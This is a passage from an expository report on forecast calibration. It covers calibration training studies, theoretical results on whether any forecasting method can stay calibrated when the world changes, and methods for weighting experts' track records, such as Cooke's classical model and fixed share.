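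The same caution applies to the finance chiefs. In the first survey of 2008, all 280 of them gave ranges that missed because the market then fell by 47%, but those misses all came from the same crash. Longer periods provide stronger evidence that their ranges were too narrow. In every long period that Boutros and colleagues checked, going back to 1960, returns varied about three times as much as the ranges implied. Only 3.5% of the ranges were as wide as that history would justify.

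Sometimes overprecision is visible before anyone knows the answer. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for 90% ranges on the future of AI, including how the best system would rank in a programming contest by 2027. The ranges were so narrow and scattered that at least half of the respondents would be wrong whatever the result, although anyone could have given a range of 0 to 100. This holds whether progress turns out fast or slow, and whether or not the questions are linked.

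### An hour of training

The best evidence that people can learn to be better calibrated comes from forecasting tournaments sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Five university teams recruited volunteers to answer questions about world events, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. One team, the Good Judgment Project, did so well that after two years IARPA stopped funding the other four.

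*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes the project's main experiment, which randomly assigned volunteers to a training course or an untrained control group. The course took at most an hour. Its first lesson was to look for a comparison class. For instance, someone asked about a no-fly zone over Syria might start with how often governments have imposed one in similar conflicts, then consider what is special about Syria. Other lessons covered how far to move a forecast on new evidence, why it helps to average independent opinions, when to use a statistical model, and which biases to watch for. Later versions added advice on politics, such as finding out who holds power and what they want, and on reviewing old forecasts to see what went wrong.

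The researchers scored forecasts with Brier's original formula, which doubles the usual score and so runs from 0 (best) to 2. Each forecast stood until the forecaster changed it, and the score for a question was the average over all the days it was open. Suppose a question is open for ten days and the event happens. A forecaster who says 25% for the first four days and 75% for the other six scores 1.125 on each of the early days and 0.125 on each of the later ones, averaging 0.525. If she had changed her forecast two days sooner, she would have scored 0.325. The scoring therefore rewards reacting early to good evidence as well as ending up with the right answer.

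Volunteers chose which questions to answer, so Chang and colleagues compared each score with the average score on the same question. Trained forecasters scored between 6% and 11% better than the control group in each of the four years. For example, if the control group averaged 0.30, the trained group would average about 0.27 to 0.28 (lower scores are better).

Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analyzed 494,552 forecasts made by 2,860 people in the first three years. Forecasters became more confident as deadlines approached and information came in, but their accuracy rose at about the same rate. Overall, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3 percentage points, and the gap was largest for the forecasts they were surest of. Training roughly halved overconfidence over the following year. The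 project also put some forecasters into teams that shared forecasts and comments through a website, and overconfidence fell to 1 point among those with both training and a team.

Moore and colleagues had reason to worry that teams would do harm, because discussion can make groups more extreme, especially when the most confident member has the most influence. They think it may have mattered that these teams never met, because people who work only through a website have less reason to hide disagreements for the sake of harmony.

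Better calibration can explain only a small part of the improvement in Brier scores. Confidence that is 3 percentage points too high on every forecast adds only 0.0018 (2 × 0.03²) to a score on this scale, while a 6% improvement on a score of 0.30 is 0.018, ten times as much. Larger errors at particular confidence levels could account for some of the difference, but most of the benefit probably came from getting better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

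The volunteers were also an unusual group. In the last two years, 83% were men and 67% had some postgraduate education. Chang and colleagues counted only people who tried more than 30 questions in a year, so their results are weak evidence about those who lost interest. From the third year, the course also taught people to pick questions on which they had an advantage, which could raise their scores without making them better at questions an employer assigned.

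### Better judgement or just less confidence?

Working experts may respond to training differently from volunteers. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024), tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial online course of three to four hours. The analysts estimated the populations of cities by giving ranges they were 90% sure contained the true figure. They also judged whether statements comparing two cities were true and rated their confidence in each answer.

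In one technique taught in the course, people imagine two bets. The first pays out if the true figure lies inside their 90% range, and the second pays the same prize with a fixed 90% chance. Anyone who prefers the second bet is less than 90% confident in their range and should widen it. People also learn to assume that their answer is wrong and think of reasons why. Between lessons, they take practice tests and compare their confidence with their results.

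On the ranges, the analysts were overconfident before the course and better calibrated after it. But on the true-or-false statements, they were underconfident before the course and more so after it. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made analysts less confident in general without helping them judge when they were likely to be wrong. The study had no untrained comparison group, and most analysts took the second test within a few days, so it can't show how much of the change would last.

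A general drop in confidence could harm these analysts' real work. Kelly and Mandel cite an analysis of more than 2,000 actual intelligence forecasts that found underconfidence, possibly because an analyst who sounds unsure is harder to blame. A course designed to reduce overconfidence is wrong for such analysts, so it would be wise to measure whether a group is overconfident or underconfident before training it.

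The kind of feedback also matters. Outcome feedback gives people the right answers, while performance feedback shows them how often they were right at each level of confidence, as Ada's table of rain forecasts does. Kelly and Mandel's review finds that performance feedback usually improves calibration. Results for outcome feedback are more mixed. It can make overconfident people underconfident, or make people feel they knew the answer all along. Students in the urn experiments learned little overall from seeing the answer after every trial.

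The Behavioural Insights Team is more optimistic. Its guide cites a review of 56 studies in which teaching people learning strategies, such as predicting their own score and checking it afterwards, improved their calibration by 0.57 standard deviations. With that improvement, the average trained person would be better calibrated than about 72% of untrained people. The guide also contrasts weather forecasters with nine physicians who estimated the chance of pneumonia in over 1,500 cases. When the physicians were 80% sure, the patient had pneumonia only about 20% of the time. The guide attributes the physicians' errors to slow feedback, but doctors also have good reason to overestimate the chance of a dangerous disease, while weather forecasters have no comparable reason to overestimate the chance of rain.

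Kang and Kim suggest a different remedy for experts who react badly to criticism. Before making predictions, participants wrote a short paragraph about values that mattered to them and how they had lived up to them. Experts who did this were less prone to overprecision after negative feedback. The test involved only 110 people and used feedback the researchers had made up, so it is too early to recommend the exercise to finance chiefs, though it would take little time to try.

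### Rare events, distant events and new conditions

The tournaments worked partly because they had plenty of outcomes to score, and rare events provide far fewer. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 1% to each of 100 unrelated events whose true probability is 3%. She is wrong by a factor of three, but there is about a one-in-five chance that at most one of the events happens, which would look like excellent calibration. Her error also worsens her Brier score by an average of only 0.0008 points per forecast on the tournament's scale. A course that improves this score by 6% could therefore leave people no better at judging disasters.

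Distant events have the opposite problem. The errors may be large, but the feedback comes too late. Each tournament lasted about nine months. Economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters were underconfident over periods of that length and became overconfident only beyond a year, so training's success in the tournaments doesn't show that it would work over the longer periods where overconfidence is worst. An AI researcher who expected a famous mathematical problem to remain unsolved until 2054 would normally have had to wait decades to find out how good that judgement was.

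Training might even make some errors more likely when conditions change. Trainees are told to start from a comparison class of past cases, which is good advice as long as the future resembles those cases. According to the Behavioural Insights Team, superforecasters had essentially perfect calibration over two years of geopolitical questions, but Todd found that superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. Their habit of starting from base rates may have contributed, but they also knew less about AI than the experts, and their errors were linked. The course taught people to update their forecasts and to allow for wildcards, but neither Chang and colleagues nor Moore and colleagues designed their experiment to compare trained and untrained people before and after a shift in conditions.

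Forecasters react to a shock they can see. Ben-David and colleagues found that executives lowered the bottom of their ranges when markets were unusually uncertain, but were still worst calibrated in those periods. When the pandemic struck in 2020, the economists in the New York Federal Reserve's analysis became about twice as uncertain about growth. Their uncertainty about inflation did not rise dramatically between 2020 and 2022, even though most of them sharply raised their inflation forecasts. In the years after the pandemic began, professional forecasters' errors grew dramatically for both growth and inflation.

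## Can any forecasting method guarantee calibration when the world changes?

A forecaster can guarantee calibration over a long run, whatever happens, if she learns every outcome and picks some of her forecasts at random. If all her forecasts can be worked out in advance, she can guarantee only a looser kind of calibration. Even with a guarantee, her forecasts may be badly wrong for a while after a change, and they may not be useful to anyone.

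### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

On one standard account of rationality, an ideal forecaster is a Bayesian. She starts with a probability for every possible course of events (her prior) and updates it by Bayes' rule as results come in. Her probabilities are coherent, which means that no set of bets she considers fair would guarantee her a loss. The statistician Philip Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that if such a forecaster learns each outcome before making her next forecast, she must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run.

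We can see why by scoring rain as 1 and a dry day as 0. When she gives a 70% chance of rain, she believes that the outcome will be 0.3 above her forecast with probability 0.7, and 0.7 below it with probability 0.3. These differences average to zero, so she sees each forecast as a fair bet, and the average gain from a long series of fair bets tends to zero. The same holds if someone picks out only certain days, such as Mondays, days after rain, or days when she said 70%, as long as they pick each day before knowing its weather.

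The proof assumes that the forecaster learns the outcomes as she goes. The forecaster in the previous section who gave 30% to each of twenty linked AI targets was coherent, but she knew that AI would reach either all of them or none, so the share reached could not be 30%. If she had learned the results one at a time, she would have moved her remaining forecasts to 0% or 100% after the first.

Dawid found his result more troubling than reassuring. Suppose that every evening a forecaster names a temperature that she thinks tomorrow's maximum is equally likely to fall above or below. After 1,000 days, the maximum has been above her figure 800 times. Anyone else would conclude that her figures are too low, but by her own beliefs each day was an independent toss of a fair coin, so the 800 were just very unlikely luck and give her no reason to change tomorrow's figure. Most sensible people would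 raise it anyway, but she would be incoherent if she did.

A change in the world can produce a record like this. One of Dawid's examples is a forecaster who assumes that every day has the same unknown chance of rain and starts with no view about that chance. After $r$ rainy days out of $n$, she forecasts $(r+1)/(n+2)$. Suppose it rains on 200 of the first 1,000 days, then the climate shifts and it rains on 600 of the next 1,000. Her forecast is 20% when the climate shifts and only 40% a thousand days later. She remains certain that she will be calibrated in the long run, because her prior assigns zero probability to any change in the chance of rain.

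In a comment printed with Dawid's article, the statistician Joseph Kadane replied that coherence was never meant to ensure good forecasts. Someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered day is coherent. Kadane also pointed out that a complete prior would already include how the forecaster would respond to every possible record and every future discovery, which is more than any human could work out.

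Dawid advised forecasters to treat their probabilities like a medical diagnosis tool, relying on them while they seem to work and revising them when their track record becomes poor. He admitted that this isn't guaranteed to improve calibration.

### A world that defeats any predictable rule

Dawid left open whether some coherent forecaster could be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none could. The simplest version of the argument, usually credited to Oakes and Dawid together, involves a rain-maker who knows the forecaster's method and can work out each forecast in advance. He makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%.

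| Forecast | Observed frequency of rain | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 90 points |
| 40% | 100% | 60 points |
| 50% | 0% | 50 points |
| 90% | 0% | 90 points |

Every gap is at least 50 points, so the forecaster's expected calibration error is at least 0.5. Learning from experience doesn't help her, because if she notices that it always rains after a low forecast and raises her forecasts, it stops raining.

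Oakes used the example of a rain-maker who sets the chance of rain in response to the forecast. If the forecast is 20%, he sets the chance to 70%, and if it is 80%, he sets the chance to 20%. Each day then has a true probability of rain, but the forecaster never states it.

People respond to forecasts, even though weather doesn't. Drivers avoid a road if they hear that it will be jammed, and fraudsters adapt to whatever a bank's software looks for. But the argument holds even if nobody responds. If the forecaster's method is predictable, the rain-maker could write out the whole sequence of wet and dry days in advance, so every such method fails on some fixed sequence of weather.

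### Is it arrogant to be certain?

In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), the philosopher Gordon Belot argues that Bayesianism requires a kind of arrogance. In one of his examples, a Bayesian sees an endless string of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and keeps judging whether the whole string is periodic. No finite number of digits can settle this, because any beginning could continue either way. Whatever her prior, there are infinitely many strings on which she never settles on the right answer, yet she must give all of these strings together a probability of zero. She can sometimes adjust her prior to handle the strings on which she failed, but she will then fail on others. Belot objects that Bayesianism doesn't allow her the natural thought that her method is good but might still fail.

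The same complaint applies to calibration. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (Belot, 2013) uses a game in which two players take turns writing the future weather, in stretches as long as they like. One wants the forecaster to end up calibrated, and the other wants her to fail. The second player can always win by following the rain-maker's rule on each turn until her record is badly wrong, however good it was before. Topologists call an outcome "typical" if the second player can always force it, so in their sense every predictable forecaster typically fails, even though a Bayesian forecaster is certain that she will end up calibrated.

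"Typical" in this sense doesn't mean probable. If a fair coin decides each day's weather, someone who always says 50% will be calibrated with probability 1, even though she fails on "typical" sequences too. Belot's result is therefore poor evidence that any particular forecaster will be miscalibrated. The charge of immodesty still stands, because it requires only that failure be a serious possibility. Kadane's objection that no finite record can contradict a claim about the infinite future doesn't fully answer the charge either. The forecaster with 800 hot days out of 1,000 is 19 standard deviations from what she expected, and she still may not conclude that her method is at fault.

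Some Bayesians can allow themselves more doubt. In *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, Weatherson (2015) accepts Belot's argument against people who give every claim one exact probability, but thinks it doesn't neatly extend to those who allow imprecise degrees of belief. Other philosophers keep exact probabilities and give up countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an endless list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their probabilities. None of these changes makes a predictable forecaster calibrated against the rain-maker.

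### How randomising helps

The rain-maker wins because he knows the forecast before he decides on the weather. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, let the forecaster choose her forecast at random. She might say 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. The rain-maker can know these probabilities and everything that has happened so far, but he has to choose the weather without seeing which forecast she draws. Foster and Vohra proved that she can then bring her long-run calibration error as close to zero as she likes, whatever he does.

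*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) sets out one proof of this, which starts with an easier game where the rain-maker must announce his strategy first, including the odds of any dice he plans to roll. The forecaster could then calculate each day's chance of rain, round it to the nearest number she is allowed to say, and be calibrated. John von Neumann showed that in a finite game where one player's loss is the other's gain, and both can randomise, neither player gains by learning the other's strategy first. So the forecaster must have some random strategy that works just as well without the announcement, though the proof doesn't show what that strategy is.

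*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives a method for calibrated forecasting. For each probability she can forecast, the forecaster keeps a tally of the actual number of rainy days minus the number her forecasts implied. Suppose she has said 40% on 50 days and it rained on 26 of them. Her forecasts implied 20 rainy days, so the tally for 40% is +6. She has also said 50% on 40 days and it rained on 17 of them, so the tally for 50% is −3.

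If a number's tally is zero, she says that number. Otherwise she looks for two neighbouring numbers where the lower one has had too much rain and the higher one too little. Such a pair always exists because there can't be too little rain on days when she said 0%, or too much on days when she said 100%. She then picks between the two at random, giving less probability to the one whose tally is further from zero. If the tally is 6 for 40% and −3 for 50%, she says 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3.

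| | Tally for 40%, if she says 40% | Tally for 50%, if she says 50% | Expected change in the sum of squared tallies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6 | −3 | |
| If it rains | 6.6 | −2.5 | +0.69 |
| If it stays dry | 5.6 | −3.5 | +0.62 |

Rain makes the 40% tally worse and the 50% tally better, while a dry day does the reverse. Foster and Hart measure overall miscalibration by the sum of the squared tallies, which starts at 45 here. The sum rises slightly on average, but by nearly the same amount in either weather, so the rain-maker gains almost nothing from choosing. If the forecaster had been certain to say 40%, he could have raised the sum by 7.56 by making it rain. Over many days the tallies stay small compared with the number of forecasts, and the remaining error shrinks if she uses more finely spaced forecasts.

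Foster and Hart call this method "backcasting" because it works by making today's errors tend to offset past ones, rather than by predicting the weather.

The guarantee also depends on keeping the random draw secret. If drivers hear a traffic forecast before they choose a route, they can react to it, and the below-50% trick works again. Foster and Hart avoid this problem with a looser definition of calibration that treats nearby forecasts, such as 49.9% and 50.1%, as almost the same. Against the rain-maker, a forecaster can then keep her forecasts close to 50%. It rains on about half of those days, so her forecasts are calibrated when pooled, and she doesn't need to randomise or hide anything. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, have the forecaster announce an interval instead of a single number, which also removes the need for a random draw.

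### What each change costs

Foster and Vohra's guarantee holds however the world changes, but its bound on calibration error is no tighter when the world is stable. Liu and colleagues improved on it with methods whose error depends on how much the world changes.

$T$ is the number of forecasts. $W$ is the number of stable stretches, which are periods when the chance of the event stays the same. $C$ is the total deviation, which is the sum of the distances between each day's true chance and the median true chance over all the days.

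Leaving out constants and logarithms, the total calibration error is then at most the smaller of

$$\sqrt{WT} \quad \text{and} \quad \sqrt{T} + (TC)^{1/3}$$

The total error is the sum of the absolute differences between the actual and predicted number of rainy days at each forecast value. Dividing it by $T$ gives the expected calibration error, with each forecast value as its own group. For 10,000 daily forecasts, the formula gives the following.

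| Chance of rain over 10,000 days | $W$ | $C$ | Total error | Per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | 1 | 0 | 100 | 1% |
| Four equal stretches at 30%, 50%, 30%, 50% | 4 | 1,000 | 200 | 2% |
| 30%, except for 20 days at 80% in the middle | 3 | 10 | 146 | 1.5% |
| Rises steadily from 30% to 32% | 10,000 | 50 | 179 | 1.8% |
| Anything at all (older guarantee, $T^{2/3}$) | any | any | 464 | 4.6% |

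The 100 in the first row comes from chance. A fair coin tossed 10,000 times typically gives about 50 more or fewer heads than expected, and no method can improve on the square root of $T$ by more than a constant factor. A stretch of 2,500 days adds about 50 for the same reason, so four of them add 200. The forecaster's total is roughly what it would be if someone told her about each change and she started afresh.

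Counting stretches works well when there are a few abrupt changes, but badly for slow drift, where every day is a new stretch. The total deviation works for drift, and also for brief disruptions, because a short shock adds little to it.

The forecaster doesn't need to know $W$ or $C$ beforehand. She starts with a guess about how unstable the world is, raises it if her error grows too large, and tests whether recent outcomes could all have come from one constant probability. Each failed test is a sign that the probability has changed. Huang and colleagues independently found the bound based on $W$, and the two teams then realised that either approach could achieve both bounds.

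The figures in the table are more useful for comparing worlds than as guarantees for any one of them. For 10,000 forecasts and a guarantee that holds 95% of the time, the logarithms in one of Liu and colleagues' theorems multiply the stable-world figure by about ten, to 10% per forecast, ignoring constants. These are upper limits, so a method may do much better in practice. Some extra error is unavoidable when the world is unpredictable. Other researchers have proved that in the worst case no method can keep total error below about $T^{0.54}$, or 145 for 10,000 forecasts, again ignoring constants.

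### Calibrated forecasts that help nobody

None of these guarantees rules out forecasts like those of Ben, who said 40% every morning. Foster and Hart (2023) give an example in which it rains every other day. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who notices the pattern and alternates between 100% and 0% to match it is also perfectly calibrated, but has a Brier score of 0. *On Individual Risk* (2014) compares a similar pair of forecasters.

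Checking the record in more detail can expose her. For instance, she says 50% on days that follow rain, and it never rains on those days. But Foster and Vohra describe a randomised method that needs no knowledge of the weather and passes any list of such checks that a computer could run. The economist Alvaro Sandroni proved a more general result. If a test ends after a set number of days, and a forecaster who knows the true chances would almost certainly pass it, then a forecaster who knows nothing can almost certainly pass it too.

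This is less serious for real forecasters than it sounds. To pass some simple tests, a forecaster without knowledge would have to factor huge numbers, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. Ignorance is also much easier to spot when two forecasters cover the same days, because comparing them can show which one is informed.

### The days just after a change

A limit on total error doesn't restrict when the errors happen. In the world with four stretches, the limit was 200. A forecaster could reach it by saying 10% on 250 days in a row after a change, when the true figure was 90%, and being exactly right on the other 9,750. If each forecast were about a different patient, 250 patients would get badly wrong forecasts despite the good long-run average.

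Errors made after a change can hide opposite errors made before it, because the two cancel out in a pooled record. The recipe with the tallies deliberately pushes later errors towards cancelling earlier ones. Foster and Vohra distinguish calibration, in which forecasts agree with past outcomes in retrospect, from merging, a stronger property in which forecasts agree with future outcomes.

All of these methods also require the forecaster to learn the outcome of each forecast before making the next. This is easy when forecasting tomorrow's rain, but a doctor who made one five-year survival forecast a day would make more than 1,800 before learning how the first turned out. Methods that adjust the ranges given by a deployed AI model have the same requirement.

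People who rely on a forecast may also have to adapt when its calibration improves. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose forecasting model was miscalibrated, so the team that ordered stock had learned to buy more than its forecasts indicated. The retailer then switched to a neural network that was calibrated and much more accurate, but it lost money until the team stopped correcting for the old model's error.

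## How should experts' track records be weighted when the best expert changes?

Giving more weight to experts with good records usually improves a combined forecast, but when conditions change, it favours experts who suited the old ones. A simple fix is to return a little weight to every expert after each outcome. This works well if outcomes arrive quickly and at least one expert suits the new conditions.

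### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known weighting method, the classical model, at Delft in the late 1980s. Analysts have since used it to assess nuclear safety, volcanic hazards and the melting of ice sheets. Before experts estimate the quantity of interest, they answer about ten "seed questions" from their own field, whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, they give a low, a middle and a high figure. The truth should fall below the low figure 5% of the time, above the high figure 5% of the time, and in each of the two ranges in between 45% of the time.

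Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the scoring. Let $N$ be the number of questions, $s_k$ the share of true answers that fell in interval $k$, and $p_k$ the share that should have. The analyst calculates

$$2N \sum_k s_k \ln \frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

and looks up the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a figure at least this large (using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom). That chance is the expert's calibration score, so 1 is the best possible.

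| True answers in each interval, out of 20 | Inside the 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 18 | 1.00 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 16 | 0.62 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 12 | 0.006 |

The last expert's 90% ranges contain the truth 60% of the time, which is as often as most professionals' do, but her score is close to zero. With the same hit rate on ten questions, she would have scored 0.10, so scores from tests of different lengths aren't comparable.

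Experts also get an information score, which is higher the narrower their ranges are. Halving the width of the ranges roughly doubles the score. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of her calibration and information scores, or zero if her calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. Calibration scores vary so much that they usually affect the weights more than information scores do. If the last expert in the table were twice as informative as the one above her, she would still get only 2% of their combined weight.

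### Do the weights improve forecasts?

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies. When the researchers set and tested the weights on the same questions, performance weights did better in 32 studies. When they set the weights on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, performance weights did better in 26. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test on held-out questions to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42. They were slightly worse calibrated than equal weights on those questions, with an average calibration score of 0.43 against 0.54, but their narrower ranges made up for the difference.

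*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that some early comparisons judged Cooke's method by its own formula, and on the same questions used to set the weights. Testing on held-out questions addresses only the second objection. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis that better addresses both. In it, the performance-weighted middle estimate was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of held-out predictions. There were 75 million of these predictions, but they came from splitting the same few dozen studies in different ways.

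The gain from weighting experts by performance looks modest. Cooke and colleagues found that combining experts' full probability distributions with equal weights made the typical error 32% smaller than averaging their middle estimates did. Adding performance weights increased the reduction to 39%. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts how uncertain they were.

The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using every possible set of 13 questions. Only eight experts received weight with any set, and seven of them received all of the weight with some sets and none with others.

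Calleo also points out that seed questions, like the forecasts of AI progress, often depend on one another. A study of political violence asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016 in each of eight regions, and one worldwide surge could push all eight above an expert's ranges. In simulations with dependent questions, the usual method rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though that estimate depends on assumptions about how the questions are related. Correcting for the dependence made the scores more meaningful but didn't improve the combined forecasts in the simulations.

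### When the test questions belong to the old conditions

Seed questions need answers that someone can check soon, but the questions that matter may concern the distant future. The expert who does best on the seed questions may not do best on the ones that matter.

Cooke and colleagues tested whether differences between experts were due to luck by shuffling the answers within each panel 1,000 times. If they were, the real panel's average calibration score should have beaten 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. This is strong evidence that some experts are better than others across one set of questions. We can infer little from it about whether the same experts will be better after conditions change, and the researchers accept that their results might not carry over if something peculiar to those questions caused the differences.

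The scoring can even favour the expert who will be less well calibrated after conditions change. Suppose Eva's ranges fit a calm period perfectly, while Finn makes his twice as wide in case of a shock. On 20 seed questions from the calm period, Eva scores 1.00 for calibration. Finn scores 0.24 because all 20 answers fall inside his ranges, when some should fall outside. His ranges are also half as informative, so Eva gets 89% of the weight. If a shock then doubles the size of typical surprises, Finn's ranges become the calibrated ones, but the weights stay the same until someone writes a new test.

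### Updating the weights after every outcome

When outcomes arrive regularly, a forecaster can update the weights after each one. The forecaster starts with equal weights, then multiplies each adviser's weight by the probability that adviser gave to what happened and rescales the weights to add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule applied to the question of which adviser is best. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the advisers' probabilities.

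Suppose adviser A assigns 90% probability to the actual outcome in each of 20 rounds, and adviser B assigns it 10%. Each round multiplies the odds in A's favour by 9, so after 20 rounds they are $9^{20}$ to 1, or about 12 billion billion to 1. If the advisers then swap accuracy, each round divides the odds by 9, and B needs 20 rounds to draw level. B would need 1,000 rounds if A had been better for 1,000.

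Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, solved this problem with a method called fixed share. In the version that Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, describe, each update ends with an extra step that collects a small fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight and returns it equally to all $n$ advisers:

$$w_i \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,w_i + \frac{\alpha}{n}$$

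With two advisers and $\alpha = 0.05$, B's weight never falls below 2.5%, however badly B does.

| Rounds since the swap | B's weight, plain updating | B's weight, fixed share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 0% | 2.8% |
| 1 | almost 0% | 22% |
| 2 | almost 0% | 71% |
| 3 | almost 0% | 93% |
| 19 | 10% | 97% |
| 20 | 50% | 97% |

B takes the lead after two rounds. Recovery is slower when the advisers' probabilities are closer together. If they gave 60% and 40% instead of 90% and 10%, B would need six rounds.

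The extra step amounts to assuming a fixed chance of change. Suppose one adviser is the right one to follow in each round. Before the next round, the right adviser is redrawn at random from all $n$ with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise stays the same. If adviser $i$ is currently the right one with probability $w_i$, the probability for the next round is $(1-\alpha)w_i + \alpha/n$, as in the formula. The redraw can land on the same adviser, so the chance of a real change is $\alpha(n-1)/n$. In the example that is 2.5% per round, or one change every 40 rounds on average.

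### What the method guarantees

The guarantee uses log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A forecast of 90% for something that happens costs 0.11, and a forecast of 10% costs 2.30. The totals in the example (rounded) are:

| | Rounds 1–20 | Rounds 21–40 | All 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better adviser in each period | 2.11 | 2.11 | 4.21 |
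| Plain updating | 2.80 | 45.36 | 48.16 |
| Fixed share, $\alpha$ = 0.05 | 3.27 | 6.05 | 9.33 |

Regret is the difference between a method's loss and the loss of some benchmark chosen in hindsight. Plain updating's regret against the best single adviser is never more than $\ln n$. That guarantee held here, but it was of little use because each adviser alone also lost about 48.

For fixed share, the benchmark can change advisers. If it splits $T$ rounds into $m$ stretches and follows the best adviser in each, the regret is at most

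$$m \ln n + (m-1)\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + (T-m)\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

The bound comes from treating the combined forecast as an average over every possible sequence of advisers, weighted by each sequence's probability under the assumed chance of change. The benchmark sequence involves $m$ picks of an adviser, each with probability $1/n$. It also involves making a new pick $m-1$ times, with probability $\alpha$ each, and making no new pick $T-m$ times, with probability $1-\alpha$ each. The product of all these probabilities is the least weight the sequence can have, and the negative logarithm of that product is the bound. In the example, the bound is 6.3 and the actual regret was 5.1.

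The bound holds for any outcomes, even if nothing like a fixed chance of change produced them. But it compares the forecast only with the advisers' own forecasts. If a change makes all the advisers wrong in the same direction, as happened to most forecasters of AI progress, switching between them won't help much.

### The price in stable periods, and the choice of α

While A was reliable, fixed share kept almost 3% of the weight on B, so it assigned a probability of 87.8% to what happened instead of 90%. That added 0.025 to its loss each round. If the advisers never swapped, this extra loss would reach about 25 over 1,000 rounds, while plain updating would lose only 0.7 more than A in total.

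The bound is tightest when $\alpha$ equals the number of changes divided by $T-1$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, but nobody knows the number of changes beforehand. With four changes in 1,000 rounds, the best $\alpha$ is about 0.4%.

| $\alpha$ | Most that fixed share can lose to the best sequence |
|---|---|
| 0.04% | 35 |
| 0.4% | 30 |
| 4% | 57 |
| 40% | 515 |

Setting $\alpha$ ten times too low adds much less loss than setting it ten times too high, because a low $\alpha$ adds loss only when a change happens, while a high one adds some in every round. In the earlier example, B would have taken the lead four rounds after the swap even with $\alpha$ at 0.04%. This is somewhat reassuring, since people are poor at allowing for how often change occurs.

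A computer can also learn $\alpha$ from the outcomes. Bousquet, in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms*, shows that this adds no more loss than estimating a coin's bias, so the added loss grows at most with the logarithm of the number of rounds. A learned rate can still mislead if changes come in clusters, and Koolen and de Rooij describe a separate method for that case.

The choice of $\alpha$ in fixed share may matter less in practice than the theory suggests. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) combined about 20 forecasts of how many hard drives would fail each quarter at a storage company. Every setting of at least $1/T$ beat the best single forecaster by 394 to 420 units of log loss. Plain Bayesian updating finished about 3 units behind that forecaster.

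Slow feedback is harder to deal with. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used fixed share to combine three forecasts of British inflation up to 24 months ahead. One used past inflation, another economy-wide data, and the third tens of thousands of individual shop prices. The combination mostly followed the past-inflation forecast before 2020, then shifted towards the shop-price forecast, which is better at capturing large shocks. It did about as well as the past-inflation forecast before 2020 and better at every horizon afterwards.

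However, the weight on shop prices did not peak until 2023. The outcome of a 24-month forecast is known only two years later, so the weights respond to forecasts made two years earlier. In the meantime, Chen and colleagues apply only the sharing step, once for each month of delay, because the right adviser might have changed since the last evidence arrived. If $\alpha$ were 5%, an adviser with all the weight would keep 53% of it after 24 months.

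### Weighting human and AI advisers

*When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) simulated five AI models, one of which deteriorated halfway through 1,000 rounds. Weights based on only the last 50 rounds quickly shifted to two models that still worked. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) combined human and AI judgements into sets of possible answers that should contain the truth a target share of the time. When the human's strategy changed, a version that kept updating stayed close to that target, while one that did not update drifted away and did not recover.

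Fixed share can give weight back to an adviser after a poor run because every adviser makes a forecast in every round. Many human–AI systems don't get a judgement from every expert on every case. In "learning to defer", a model answers some cases itself and passes the rest to a human expert, so the system gets evidence of the expert's accuracy only from the cases it passes on. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) presents a system of this kind for experts whose accuracy changes, for example because they get tired. In tests with experts simulated from the records of three real people labelling images, it raised accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points compared with a system that did not account for time.

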